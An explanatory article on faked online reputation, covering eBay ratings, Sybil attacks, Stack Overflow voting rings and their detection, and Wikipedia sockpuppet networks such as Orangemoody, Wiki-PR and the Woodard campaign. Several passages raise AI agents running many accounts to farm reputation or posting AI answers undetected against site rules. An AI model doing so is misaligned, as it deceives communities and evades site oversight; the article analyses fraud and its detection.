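# Voting rings, sockpuppet networks and AI agents that build up online trust

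## How online reputation works and how it is faked

Online reputation is a public record or score of an account's past conduct that other people use to decide whether to trust that account. Examples include seller ratings on eBay, points on Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers), stars on the code-hosting site GitHub and edit histories on Wikipedia. People have faked such records for about as long as sites have kept them. They vote for their friends, review their own products under other names, or run networks of false accounts. AI agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps (posting, reviewing, submitting code) with little human direction, can now do the same. Researchers have already found 1,140 accounts on X running automated conversations with generative AI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online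 platforms* (2025).

### Why strangers need a record

When two people deal with each other repeatedly, each has seen how the other behaved before and knows that the other can reward or punish them later. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called the prospect of later dealings "the shadow of the future". *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) points out that strangers on the internet have neither past dealings to judge by nor the prospect of later ones. A public record substitutes for both, because the buyer can read what earlier customers wrote, and the seller knows that later customers will read what this one writes. Without such a record, buyers cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones, so they offer everyone a low price, and the careful sellers leave.

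An online reputation system needs accounts that last, feedback that stays visible, and people who act on that feedback. In practice, such systems worked well enough to make a good record valuable, which gave people a reason to fake one. Resnick and colleagues thought that in theory these systems shouldn't work at all, because raters gain nothing by leaving feedback, unhappy buyers fear retaliation, and groups of sellers can inflate one another's ratings.

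Online reputation brings attention, because counts of views, comments and followers influence what a site shows the next visitor. These counts are cheap to inflate. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 finding that about ten euros bought some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical social media post.

Reputation can also let an account do more on a site. On Stack Overflow, an account has traditionally needed 15 points to vote a post up, 3,000 to vote to close someone else's question, and 10,000 to reach many of the moderators' tools. Stack Overflow's *New 10k Rep Tools Now Available* (2009) repeated the promise to users that "once the system learns to trust you, you'll be able to edit anything". A faked score on a site like this gives its holder some control over what other people can post.

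And it brings sales, which are the easiest of these benefits to put a number on.

### What a good record was worth on eBay

By the mid-2000s, at least 15 studies had compared the prices that eBay sellers with different ratings got. Most found that better ratings went with better results, but sellers with long records probably also write better listings and answer emails faster, so such comparisons can overstate the effect of the rating itself. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by using a randomized experiment.

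One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative comment. Swanson opened seven new eBay identities with no record and put together 200 pairs of closely matched lots. A random device determined which lot in each pair was listed under the old name and which under a new one. He listed the two lots in different weeks, with the same opening price, shipping terms and service. A pricing mistake ruled out two pairs, leaving 198.

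The old name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%, a gap that chance could plausibly explain. The researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. That result is barely statistically significant, and only with a one-sided test. Some of the premium may also have come from personal experience with Swanson rather than the public score, because people who had left Swanson feedback before the experiment accounted for 24% of the bidding on the old name's lots and 11% on the others.

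The 8.1% estimate comes from one dealer's postcard sales. The evidence that reputation helps sellers in general is much stronger. Jiao and Przepiorka (2021) pooled 107 studies of online markets and confirmed the effect, though its size varied. Even a small premium adds up, since the seller can collect it on every sale.

In a smaller follow-up, the researchers gave some of the new identities one or two negative comments and then sold another 35 matched pairs. Surprisingly, the comments had no measurable effect. Their best guess was that buyers looked at the net score on the listing and never clicked through to the details. With so few pairs, the researchers could also have missed a small effect.

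One dealer, Swanson, ran eight apparently unrelated shops for months, and no buyer wrote to say they had noticed. eBay accepted feedback only from people who had completed an auction together, so the researchers bought lots from Swanson's new identities to qualify.

### Sockpuppets, voting rings and Sybil attacks

An operator is the person or organisation that controls an account or an AI agent. A sockpuppet is an account presented as independent of another account with the same operator, as Swanson's seven new shops were. Some researchers use the word more broadly. In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) count any account whose user controls another during the same period, and note that not all are malicious. Their definition covers separate work and hobby accounts that someone keeps without deceiving anybody.

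A voting ring is a group of accounts that vote for one another to raise their scores. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021) found that voting rings were the most common kind of reputation fraud described in users' discussions of cheating on that site. One person can run a ring using sockpuppets, but a ring can also be made up of real friends or classmates with one account each, whom identity checks would not stop.

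The most general term is Sybil attack: gaining influence in a system by presenting one actor as many identities. It comes from computer security.

### One actor, many identities

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. These networks use redundancy for protection. If five machines hold copies of a file, one dishonest machine can't destroy it, as long as the five are really separate machines. Douceur distinguishes the entity (the actual machine or person) from the identity (the name it presents) and asks how a participant who sees only messages could tell that two identities belong to different entities.

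To check whether two online identities belong to different entities, a participant can ask a trusted agency, run tests, or take the word of others. A useful test is one that a single entity could not pass for two identities at once, such as solving two hard computational puzzles within a time limit. Without a trusted agency, however, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants, rounded down to a whole number, so someone with the power of a thousand ordinary computers can pass as a thousand people. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, the attacker can create unlimited identities by passing one test, freeing the machine, and taking the next under a new name.

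Relying on others to vouch for newcomers fails in a similar way. Suppose a system accepts any newcomer vouched for by *q* accepted identities. Once attackers hold *q* accepted identities, they can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. If honest participants check newcomers at different times, even one attacker with minimal resources can present a different name to each group of *q* honest participants. With *C* honest participants, the attacker gains *C*/*q* false identities, so a network of 10,000 that requires ten vouchers would let in 1,000.

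These attacks fail only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of participants who must vouch for a new identity exceeds the number of dishonest participants in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network, which seems right. The vouching result applies fairly directly to reputation, because upvotes and good reviews are a kind of vouching. One operator with a handful of established accounts can raise the reputation of any number of new ones.

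It is less clear how much this matters for a website, which does have a central authority in the company or foundation that runs it. In principle the site could issue one account per person, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring this, and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive at scale. Many sites settle for sending a code to a phone number.

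*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the study behind the Cambridge figures, tracks what vendors charge to pass phone verification on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 for the United States and $0.10 for the United Kingdom, against $4.93 for Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. List prices can understate the real cost because many attempts fail. When the University of Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Still, phone verification gives most sites only a weak form of the central authority that Douceur's argument requires.

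### Why free names make newcomers suspect

Punishment is also weaker when identities are easy to create, because the owner of an account with a bad record can abandon it and come back under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) uses a simple game to work out the consequences.

Players meet in random pairs each round, and each player cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Everyone can see the full history attached to a name. In each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives.

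Cooperation holds up when names are permanent. Players cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everybody else, so a cheat gains a point now but loses more than that in the next round. If new names are free, the cheat can register again and be treated like any other newcomer. The only way to make this unprofitable is to treat newcomers worse. In the arrangement that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them some of the time.

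Honest newcomers pay these dues too, and that is the social cost in the title. As a share of what full cooperation would produce, the average payoff falls to

1 − α/(2 − α).

If players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), the loss is about 5%. If they stay for four (α = 0.25), it is about 14%, so the loss is larger where turnover is high. In theory, everyone could trust newcomers until the first time anybody cheats, and then stop cooperating altogether, but a single typing mistake would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than making newcomers accept worse treatment at first.

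In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to stop people from shedding a bad reputation by taking a new name. One is an entry fee, which makes new names expensive, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats also shuts out poor honest users. They prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who each person is and issues them one pseudonym per site, using encryption so that even the intermediary can't link the person to the pseudonym. This keeps people anonymous while tying them to their record on each site. However, it requires a central authority, and it fails to the extent that people lend or sell their identities.

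Distrust of newcomers also makes old accounts valuable. Vendors in the Cambridge study resell existing accounts and "farm" new ones. This distrust deters fraud only when building a trusted account is a burden for the operator, and for a human much of that burden is the time and patience required. An AI agent that can post sensibly for months across many accounts would probably make the process much easier.

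### Telling faked records from earned ones

Sites that cannot stop false accounts at registration have to look for them afterwards. A detection signal is a measurable trace that distinguishes faked reputation from earned reputation. The main families are:

- writing: shared vocabulary, punctuation and turns of phrase that suggest one author behind several accounts;
- timing: bursts of activity, matching hours, or lockstep, in which the same group of accounts acts on the same group of targets within short periods;
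- links between accounts: who votes for, reviews or answers whom, and whether a cluster mostly serves itself;
- devices and network addresses: traces in a site's technical logs that connect accounts to the same machine or connection;
- money trails: payments for accounts, reviews or votes;
- proof of interaction: evidence that a reviewer really bought, used or worked with the thing under review, such as eBay's completed auction;
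- verified identity: a phone number, an identity document or a third party's word that a distinct person stands behind the account;
- conduct after gaining privileges: what the account does once it can close questions, block users or merge code.

Some of these signals are much harder to fake than others, and investigators often combine them. For instance, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues searched Stack Overflow for isolated clusters of users who kept answering one another's questions, then singled out the clusters that did so too quickly for outsiders to join in.

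Any such method will sometimes produce false positives, which are honest accounts or products wrongly flagged as fake. Precision is the share of flagged accounts or products that really are fake. If a site flags 100 accounts and 80 are fake, precision is 80%, and the other 20 were flagged wrongly. Wikipedia suspends accounts judged to be fake, so Raszewski and De Kock treat confidence in each accusation as the priority. High precision is difficult to reach when fakes are rare, because even a small error rate among many honest accounts can produce more false positives than correct detections.

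Faked reputation is also hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the fakes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used Stack Overflow's own penalties as a stand-in and found that the site had taken points away from around 60–80% of the users their methods flagged. The rest could be false positives or cheats the site had missed. The researchers interpreted the unpunished members of the clusters they found as missed cheats.

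## Voting rings on Stack Overflow

Members of Stack Overflow vote one another's questions and answers up or down, and those votes turn into points. Points unlock privileges, so a group can gain privileges by voting for its own members.

### From votes to privileges

An upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points. The asker can accept one answer, which gives the answerer another 15 points and the asker 2. An upvote on a question also earns 10 points, though for years it earned only 5. A downvote takes 2 points from the author. Members can also offer some of their own points as a bounty for a good answer.

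A user's reputation total is a loose guide to skill. In *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, Wang, German and colleagues studied 93,053 users with at least 1,000 points. About 14% had earned most of their points by asking questions. For the typical user, 12% of the total came from a single answer, while about a third of their answers had earned nothing. One answer had earned its author about 279,000 points. Dishonest scores are harder to spot because honest users can also earn their points very unevenly.

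An account needs 125 points to vote posts down. Users elect the site's full moderators, but an account with enough points gets several similar powers without an election.

Suppose two accounts repeatedly answer each other's questions, and the asker always accepts and upvotes the answer. Each answer then earns 25 points. Five answers each would be enough for both accounts to cast downvotes, but the 3,000 points needed to vote to close questions would take 120 answers each. A pair that wanted the stronger privileges would leave a long public record, although a bigger ring could put more votes on each answer and need fewer posts.

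### How the site cancels votes

In December 2008 Stack Overflow began running a daily script to cancel suspicious votes. It extended the system in March 2009 and described the changes in a post titled *More Voting Anomalies*. The site could now detect sockpuppets automatically, and it would delete any it caught voting and cancel their votes. It would also nullify voting patterns "too far outside the statistical norm". The post was admittedly "coy" about the tests, because users might adapt to them if they knew the details.

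Stack Overflow promised not to ban anybody and said it would instead undo the rings' votes every day "like clockwork". It also argued that earning points honestly would always be easier than cheating, though AI agents may have made that less true.

The tests are secret, so outsiders can't check how often they go wrong. But outsiders can see some of the results, because each user's reputation history shows two kinds of correction.

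"Voting corrected" means that the site has cancelled a run of votes by one user on many posts by the same author within a short period. This process, called serial-vote reversal, is mostly automatic. It applies regardless of the voter's motive, so someone who loves one answer and then upvotes everything else by its author gets the same treatment as a sockpuppet.

"User was removed" means that an account that had voted for the author no longer exists, so its votes are gone too. The owner may have broken the rules or asked to leave. If the account had cast many votes, staff can decide to keep them.

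Some reputation corrections are large enough to suggest that a voting ring was broken up. One user with 2,181 points had lost 940 when a single voter's account disappeared. Another lost 1,820 points to reversed votes in one day.

### Six ways to game the score

To learn what kinds of cheating users had noticed, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues read 1,697 posts from the boards where members discuss the site itself. Their 2021 preprint lists the six kinds of gaming described here. The published version by Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2024), *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing*, lists four.

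Four of the ways people game Stack Overflow raise a user's score or standing. Voting rings are the most familiar. In bounty gaming, a member uses bounties to pass points to a friend. In one case, a high-scoring user put bounties on three questions to reward existing answers, so that the answerer would reach the level for moderation privileges. Edit gamers make trivial changes to other people's posts, because each accepted edit earns 2 points. Badge hunters try to collect the site's awards. For example, one badge rewards a popular answer to an unpopular question, so a group can vote the question down and the answer up.

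The other two hurt someone else. Revenge voters downvote a person's posts after an argument, and members of a "closing ring" work together to get a person's questions closed.

Voting rings came up most often, but Mazloomzadeh and colleagues had found the posts by searching for "voting ring", so that ranking is weak evidence of how common each kind is. Only 26 of the 1,697 posts were about voting rings. The researchers added 48 more and used all 74 to work out how rings look to outsiders.

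### Looking for rings in who answers whom

Stack Overflow's public data doesn't show who voted for whom, so the researchers looked at members answering one another's questions, a visible activity that often goes with ring voting. Their first algorithm works in four steps.

1. It selects every pair of users in which each has answered at least one of the other's questions. In the September 2018 data, this left 21,072 users and 50,331 answers.
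2. It builds a graph, which is a network of dots and lines. Each user is a dot, and each answer is a link from the asker to the answerer, labelled with how long the answer took and whether the asker accepted it.
3. It divides the graph into communities, meaning groups with many links inside and few to the outside.
4. It flags communities that pass further tests for isolation, number of links, speed or acceptance.

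The third step uses the Louvain method, a standard way of finding communities in large networks. Louvain tries to maximise a quantity called modularity, which compares the links inside each community with the number that chance would produce:

Q = (1/2m) Σ [A_ij − k_i k_j/2m] δ(c_i, c_j).

The sum runs over all pairs of users *i* and *j*. A_ij is the number of links between them, k_i and k_j are their total numbers of links, and *m* is the number of links in the whole graph. The fraction k_i k_j/2m is the number of links the pair would have on average if all users kept their total numbers of links but linked at random. The last term, δ, equals 1 if the two users are in the same community and 0 otherwise.

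In a graph of about 50,000 links, two users with 13 links each would have about 0.002 links with each other by chance (13 × 13/100,000). If all 13 of their links are with each other, putting them in the same community raises modularity. Louvain starts with every user in a separate community and moves users between communities as long as the moves raise modularity.

The fourth step matters because a tight community could still be a group of enthusiasts for an obscure programming language. One version of the algorithm flags a community only if it has no links to outsiders, it has at least a set number of links inside, and its members gave every answer within a set time. The researchers give the example of a pair like the one above, with 13 answers between them, all given within 24 hours. With thresholds of 8 links and 24 hours, the algorithm flags both users because the pair is isolated, has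 more than enough links and meets the time limit.

A second version replaces the speed test with a requirement that askers have accepted every answer inside the community. A third looks for members who post nearly identical questions or answers. Researchers have also adapted the general idea, which is to search a network for suspicious groups, to Amazon reviewers and GitHub stars.

Two of these tests have weaknesses. The speed test is meant to show that members answer before outsiders get a chance, but its 24-hour limit leaves outsiders plenty of time. When Mazloomzadeh and colleagues tightened the limit to one hour, the number of flagged communities fell from 37 to 3. The isolation test may mislead because the graph seems to contain only pairs of users who have answered each other's questions. Two colleagues who often help each other could look isolated even if they had also answered hundreds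 of strangers, as long as none of those strangers had answered one of their questions.

### Looking for sudden jumps

Some cheats don't belong to an obvious group, so the second algorithm ignores connections and looks only at how fast a score grows. It takes each user's gain between two copies of the site's data, three months apart, and compares it with the average gain among active users:

Φ = (user's gain − average gain) / average gain.

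The average gain over three months was around 15 points, so a user who gained 1,500 would have a Φ of 99. The researchers tried cutoffs of 28, 65 and 130, which correspond to gains of roughly 435, 990 and 1,965 points.

Those gains are far above average but not necessarily strange. A gain of 990 points in three months is about one upvote a day on an answer. Someone who wrote a few very popular answers years ago could collect that without logging in. The lowest cutoff flagged 20,566 users and the highest flagged 1,858, and many of these users were probably just good at answering questions.

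### What it means that 60–80% had lost points

The researchers checked the results against flagged users' reputation histories. They counted a user as a probable cheat if the history had at least one "voting corrected" or "user was removed" entry. The results varied a lot between tests.

| What the test looked for | Users checked | Had lost points to a correction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Isolated group, at least 8 links, every answer within 24 hours | 111 | 73% |
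| Isolated group, at least 10 links, every answer accepted | 64 | 69% |
| Isolated group with nearly identical questions | 81 | 41% |
| Isolated group with nearly identical questions and answers | 16 | 62% |
| Score jump, cutoff 28 | 84 | 61% |
| Score jump, cutoff 65 | 87 | 86% |
| Score jump, cutoff 130 | 91 | 87% |

The averages were 58% for the group tests and 78% for the jump tests, which gives the headline figure of about 60–80%. A user's history can show an entry for lost points after just one upvoter's account is removed, so the figure means little unless ordinary active users have such entries far less often. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues don't report how often users with similar scores and equally long histories lose points this way.

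The closest thing to a comparison is a sample of 100 users whose scores had risen faster than average between September and December 2018. Only 7% had a correction, but that figure covers just three months. The researchers don't mention the same limit for the flagged users, and those with corrections averaged five to seven each, so their histories probably went back much further. If 7% of ordinary active users had a correction every three months, chosen at random each time, about 77% would have at least one after five years. This calculation is crude because the same people probably get corrected repeatedly, but it shows that a figure in this range could come mostly from being active for a long time.

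The researchers also sampled users whom the algorithms hadn't flagged. The paper doesn't directly report how many of them had lost points, but its other results imply that, for the 24-hour group test, about 10 had corrections and about 70 didn't. That is roughly one in eight, well below the 73% among flagged users. But most people on a site like this get few votes and so have few to lose, and nothing suggests that the researchers matched the two samples for score or age.

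The size of the losses is more revealing. Among users with corrections, those the jump tests had flagged had lost an average of 147 points over about seven corrections. That is around 21 points, or two upvotes, per correction, and the total is less than 1% of their average score of 19,190. This looks a lot like the effect of strangers closing their accounts after upvoting a couple of someone's answers. Users in the flagged groups had lost more, about 260 points out of 5,501, or nearly 50 points per correction, which is more consistent with concentrated voting.

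The timing of corrections also supports the group method. The 24-hour test flagged 30 groups in which someone had lost points, and 80% of these had a correction between the group's first question and its last answer. This support is only modest, because that period could have been long.

The data are also biased in the other direction, because when Stack Overflow bans someone outright, the account and its posts disappear. The study may therefore have missed some of the worst cheats. The group method probably finds some rings, but the evidence for the jump method is weak. A fairer test would compare flagged users with unflagged users who had similar scores and had been active for as long, and would count only large losses.

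### Rings of real friends

Of the groups flagged by the 24-hour test, 81% had at least one member with a correction, but only 54% had corrections for every member. For the test based on accepted answers, the figures were 86% and 34%. The researchers suspect that Stack Overflow missed the members without corrections. But the site has access to the actual votes and its own technical logs, so it may have had good reason not to correct them.

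Friends, classmates and colleagues can easily look like a voting ring because they tend to work on the same problems, see one another's questions early and know who can answer them. If they answer honestly and vote normally, flagging them is a false positive. If they upvote one another out of loyalty, the site is right to cancel the votes but would be wrong to treat their accounts as sockpuppets.

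Moderators have to make this judgement with incomplete information. In one case that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote, two accounts had only answered and voted for each other. A moderator assumed they were a ring, deleted one and suspended the other. The advice to the suspended user was "don't just vote on one user". In another case, the site deleted an account that had contributed little apart from coordinated votes. The owner's friends who had written more useful posts received a warning and had their votes cancelled. That seems sensible, because cancelling a vote harms an honest person far less than deleting an account.

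### Votes, AI answers and reputation in 2026

Stack Overflow has recently made it easier for newcomers to take part. In November 2025, it began giving all users up to five "free votes" a week, which they can cast before they reach the usual thresholds. Previously, a new sockpuppet had to earn 15 points before it could upvote anything, and free votes weaken that small barrier. The staff knew about the risk. They had designed an earlier voting experiment to measure fraud and sockpuppet votes, and planned to stop it if the results looked bad. Early in 2026, the site also dropped the 20-point requirement for joining public chat rooms.

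In February, Stack Overflow let all users post questions asking for opinions and recommendations. This could make ring votes harder to recognise, because ten upvotes on an opinion don't look odd to an expert the way ten upvotes on a wrong answer do.

Moderators banned AI-written answers as a temporary measure on 5 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, and the ban was still in force in the July 2026 revision of Stack Overflow's *Policy*. It covers using a chatbot to write an answer or to reword one. The original complaint was that the answers were often wrong but looked good, and that thousands of them had swamped the volunteers who check posts. Models have become much more accurate since then, but the problem of volume remains. According to Stack Overflow's help page on generative AI, the site will probably delete any AI-written post it identifies, along with "any reputation earned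 from it". An AI agent can therefore build up reputation on the main site only by breaking the rules without getting caught.

In June 2026 Stack Overflow launched a separate trial site, Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents post solutions, vote, and report whether other agents' solutions worked. Agents earn reputation there too. In its announcement, the company emphasises checking other agents' work over writing posts, though according to its instructions for agents, a useful post can also raise its author's score. In the same instructions, the company defines posting or voting solely to "farm reputation" as misuse and adds that "Self-activity does not build reputation".

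To enforce that, Stack Overflow has to know which agents belong to the same operator. People register their agents by logging in with a Stack Overflow account, so it can at least discount votes between agents on one account. It would be harder to catch someone with several accounts, or two owners whose agents favour each other. Stack Overflow hopes that owners will protect their "established human reputation", but the owner in the announcement's sample profile has only 101 points.

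Meanwhile, new questions on the main site fell from more than 200,000 a month at the peak in 2014 to 3,862 a month by the end of 2025. With fewer active users, a ring's votes may stand out more. But the remaining regulars will also encounter one another more often, so a test that looks for small groups answering each other's questions may flag more honest users than it did in 2018.

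## Paid sockpuppet networks on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors judge an account mostly by its age and past edits, since the site has no equivalent of Stack Overflow's points. They settle disputes by discussion, so an operator gains from having several accounts that look like unconnected volunteers. On the English edition, an account automatically becomes "autoconfirmed" after four days and ten edits, which lets it rename pages and edit some that newcomers can't. Stronger powers, such as blocking users, require other editors' approval, but a few sockpuppets have obtained even those.

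Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy permits second accounts for some purposes but forbids using them to make a position seem to have more support than it does. Editing limits apply to people rather than accounts, so a second account doesn't let anyone undo other editors' work more often.

### Orangemoody: charging for rejected articles

On 31 August 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, announced that volunteers had blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles those accounts had created. *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing* (Price, 2015) quotes the Foundation's statement that most of the articles were about businesses, business people or artists. The articles were generally promotional, and many may have infringed copyright.

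The operators looked for people whose drafts Wikipedia's reviewers had declined or whose articles had been deleted, and offered to get the article published for a fee. They usually claimed to be Wikipedia editors or administrators. The Independent's *Wikipedia rocked by 'rogue editors' blackmail scam targeting small businesses and celebrities* put the fee at up to several hundred pounds, sometimes followed by monthly payments to "protect" the article. In some cases, the operators may have caused the original removal themselves.

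The victims included a holiday company, a jewellery designer and a *Britain's Got Talent* contestant. The holiday company's manager had tried to create a page only that June, as The Signpost's *Orangemoody sockpuppet case sparks widespread coverage* (2015) recounts. (The Signpost is a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors.)

The accounts made small, acceptable edits until they became autoconfirmed. This gave each one a short history of apparently useful work, though ten minor edits is a very easy requirement to meet. A client who had just been rejected would have had little idea how to tell a real administrator from an impostor.

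The case is named after Orangemoody, the first paid account that volunteers identified. Slate's *Wikipedia bans 318 accounts for doing clandestine brand promotion* (2015), whose headline transposes two digits in the number of accounts, dates the start of the inquiry to early July. Investigators started with Orangemoody, used technical records to find other accounts, and compared what the accounts had written. Volunteers concluded from the similarity of the edits that one coordinated group had made them, but didn't establish who was in it.

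### What CheckUser and edit comparisons can show

The technical records came from CheckUser, a tool that only a small group of trusted volunteers can use. It shows which network addresses an account has edited from, which other accounts have used those addresses, and some details of their browsers. If two supposedly unrelated accounts share an unusual browser and keep switching between the same two home connections, one person probably runs both.

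A shared IP address alone proves much less, because everybody in a school or office may have the same one. Mobile networks can also put many customers behind one address and move each customer from one address to another. Different addresses don't prove that accounts are independent either, since one person can edit from home, from a phone and through a service that hides the original address.

CheckUser records expire after about 90 days. This may be why the evidence in the Orangemoody case went back only to April, although Slate reports that the investigators suspected that the operation began earlier.

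The other kind of evidence is behaviour, which anyone can study because Wikipedia publishes nearly every edit. Volunteers look for accounts that promote the same client, cite the same obscure websites, describe their edits in the same words or take over from one another on the same articles. This evidence can link accounts that were active years apart. But it's hard to tell from it whether ten accounts belong to one person, ten employees following the same instructions or ten fans who have read the same article.

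### Wiki-PR: one firm, many real people

Wiki-PR, an American consulting firm, created and maintained articles for paying clients. An investigation that began in 2012 led Wikipedia to block about 250 accounts in 2013. The volunteers' case file listed 323 confirmed accounts and 84 suspected ones, according to *Wiki-PR's extensive network of clandestine paid advocacy exposed* (The ed17, 2013). By 2013, the firm charged about $2,000 or more per article, plus $99 a month to police other people's changes to it.

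CheckUser worked poorly in this case because Wiki-PR hired remote freelancers, who worked from many different networks. The freelancers' citations were more useful evidence. The firm planted articles on business websites that accept anyone's submissions, then cited those articles as sources on Wikipedia. The same websites kept turning up, which helped investigators find more of the firm's work.

Wiki-PR's customers linked the firm to the suspected accounts. Simon Owens, a journalist at the Daily Dot, emailed a few dozen companies whose articles came from those accounts. Four replied, and all four said they had hired Wiki-PR and hadn't known it was breaking Wikipedia's rules.

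Volunteers had named the file Morning277, after the first account they found. Its owner, a paid editor named Wood, later told the International Business Times that the account had no connection with Wiki-PR and that most of its edits were unpaid. Wood had an obvious reason to say so, but if it was true, the volunteers had merged at least two separate paid operations because their edits looked alike. Wiki-PR's chief executive also maintained that its editors were real people, not sockpuppets. Hiring separate people to promote a client's interests in secret is still deceptive, but it is different from one person running many accounts.

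Wikipedia banned Wiki-PR and everyone working for it in October 2013. In June 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation changed its terms of use to require paid editors to disclose who they work for. Its staff also became more involved in investigations. According to The Signpost, they had only monitored the volunteers' inquiry into Wiki-PR but took an active part in the one into Orangemoody.

Companies still sell Wikipedia editing, but buyers often pay and receive no article. The Signpost (2024) estimated that over 95% of these companies were scams.

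### One composer in 335 languages

In late 2024, David Woodard, a fairly obscure American composer and artist, had articles in more language editions of Wikipedia than any other subject. The number eventually reached 335. *The article in the most languages*, by the volunteer editor Grnrchst (2025), traced how this had happened and found that existing editors had independently created only six of the articles.

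An account called Swmmng had done much of the early work. It started in 2015 with some good articles on Czech art. Between August 2017 and March 2019, it created articles about Woodard in at least 92 languages, about one every six days. Most were very short, and Swmmng very likely used machine translation to write them. In March 2019 another editor asked Swmmng about the articles, and the campaign nearly stopped.

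The creation of Woodard articles resumed in December 2021 in a form that was harder to notice. By June 2025, 183 accounts had each created one Woodard article, each on a different edition of Wikipedia. Every account put a single image on its user page, made dozens of minor edits to unrelated articles, added the Woodard article, made about a dozen more edits and then stopped editing. To volunteers on any one edition, the account looked like an ordinary newcomer interested in an American composer, and the repetition was obvious only to someone who compared editions.

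Grnrchst did that by hand, going through all 335 articles and following small changes between them. In 2023, for example, Woodard's middle name, James, began to appear in new articles. Accounts and unregistered editors then added it to dozens of old ones in early 2024. Several of the main accounts also shared Swmmng's unusual mix of interests and described their edits in identical words. Someone had added Woodard's name to at least 93 articles, including the one on pliers, on English Wikipedia alone.

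Grnrchst came to believe that Woodard, or someone close to him, ran the network. A formal sockpuppet investigation later confirmed the connections between the main accounts. This is good evidence that the same person or group controlled them, but weaker evidence of who that was.

The network used as many as 200 accounts and also made many edits without an account. Stewards, the volunteers who help smaller editions, deleted 235 of the articles, and local editors dealt with most of the rest. Within about a month of the full report on 30 June 2025, only 20 remained. One editor on the edition in Tumbuka, a language of southern Africa, had felt "hope and joy" that its small community had gained a native speaker, but then learned that the newcomer was one of the sockpuppets.

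The network took a decade to expose, largely because exposure depended on someone choosing to investigate. Italian editors had noticed irregularities and deleted their article, and Polish editors had set theirs aside as gibberish, but the campaign continued elsewhere.

### Masked addresses and temporary accounts

Much of Grnrchst's evidence came from edits that people made without logging in. Wikipedia used to publish these editors' network addresses, so anyone could see that many Woodard edits came from Prague. Many others came through open proxies, which are computers that relay traffic for strangers and hide where it started. Wikipedia blocks the ones it finds. Commercial VPNs and privacy features in phones and browsers now hide many honest people's addresses too, so a hidden address is weak evidence of bad intent.

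In November 2025, English Wikipedia stopped publishing the IP addresses of people who edit without logging in. They now get a temporary account, which a cookie ties to their browser for up to 90 days. Administrators and certain experienced editors can still look up the address behind the account, but only while Wikipedia keeps the record, which is also about 90 days. This protects people who could get into trouble for what they write, but a volunteer investigating a ten-year campaign in 2035 won't have the public trail of addresses that Grnrchst had. CheckUser still works on registered accounts, but long investigations will have to rely more on how editors behave.

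### Can software find the networks?

In a 2025 study, Raszewski and De Kock tried to automate part of the behavioural comparison. They collected 23,610 past sockpuppet investigations from Wikipedia. For each, they took the article titles and the short messages editors write to describe their changes. They added messages by other editors from the same articles and period, so that a program couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic.

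Volunteers often start an investigation with one suspect, so Raszewski and De Kock trained a program on the busiest account in each group and tested whether it could recognise edits by the group's other accounts. One account may provide only about ten messages, which is very little to learn a writing style from.

Their solution was meta-learning, which means training a general model on many investigations so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The method they used, Reptile, copies the general model, trains the copy briefly on one investigation and then moves the general model part of the way towards the copy:

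θ ← θ + ε(θ′ − θ).

Here θ is the general model's internal settings, θ′ is the copy's settings after five training steps, and ε is the size of the move, which was 0.2. Repeating this move over 12,194 investigations gives a starting point close to the settings that suit many different cases.

On 1,355 investigations held out for testing, the model's precision averaged 69% with meta-learning and 60% without it. It caught nearly the same share of sockpuppet edits either way (about 71% and 70%), so the gain came almost entirely from fewer false accusations. A more conventional approach, which trained one model on all the old cases together before adapting it, reached only 51% precision.

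Even 69% precision is probably optimistic, because sockpuppets had written about a third of the edits in the test. If they had written one in ten and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to roughly 30%. But these figures are for single edits, and an investigator could combine many edits by the same account, which would reduce random errors but not systematic ones. For example, in one poorly handled case, the sockpuppets usually gave only the name of the section they had edited, as many honest editors do.

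About a quarter of the edits had no message, which left the program with only the article title. Raszewski and De Kock suggest also giving the program the changes made to the articles. They conclude that it can't replace human investigators, though it could supply extra evidence or suggest accounts to examine. The program learned only from networks that volunteers had already caught, so it could do worse on better-hidden ones.

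In *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, used semantic clustering to group edits by meaning, even when their wording differed. One cluster contained nine editors and four sockpuppets, and the two most active sockpuppets belonged to the same user. All the sockpuppets' edits updated statistics, including army sizes, in a table on the page about relations between Russia and Ukraine.

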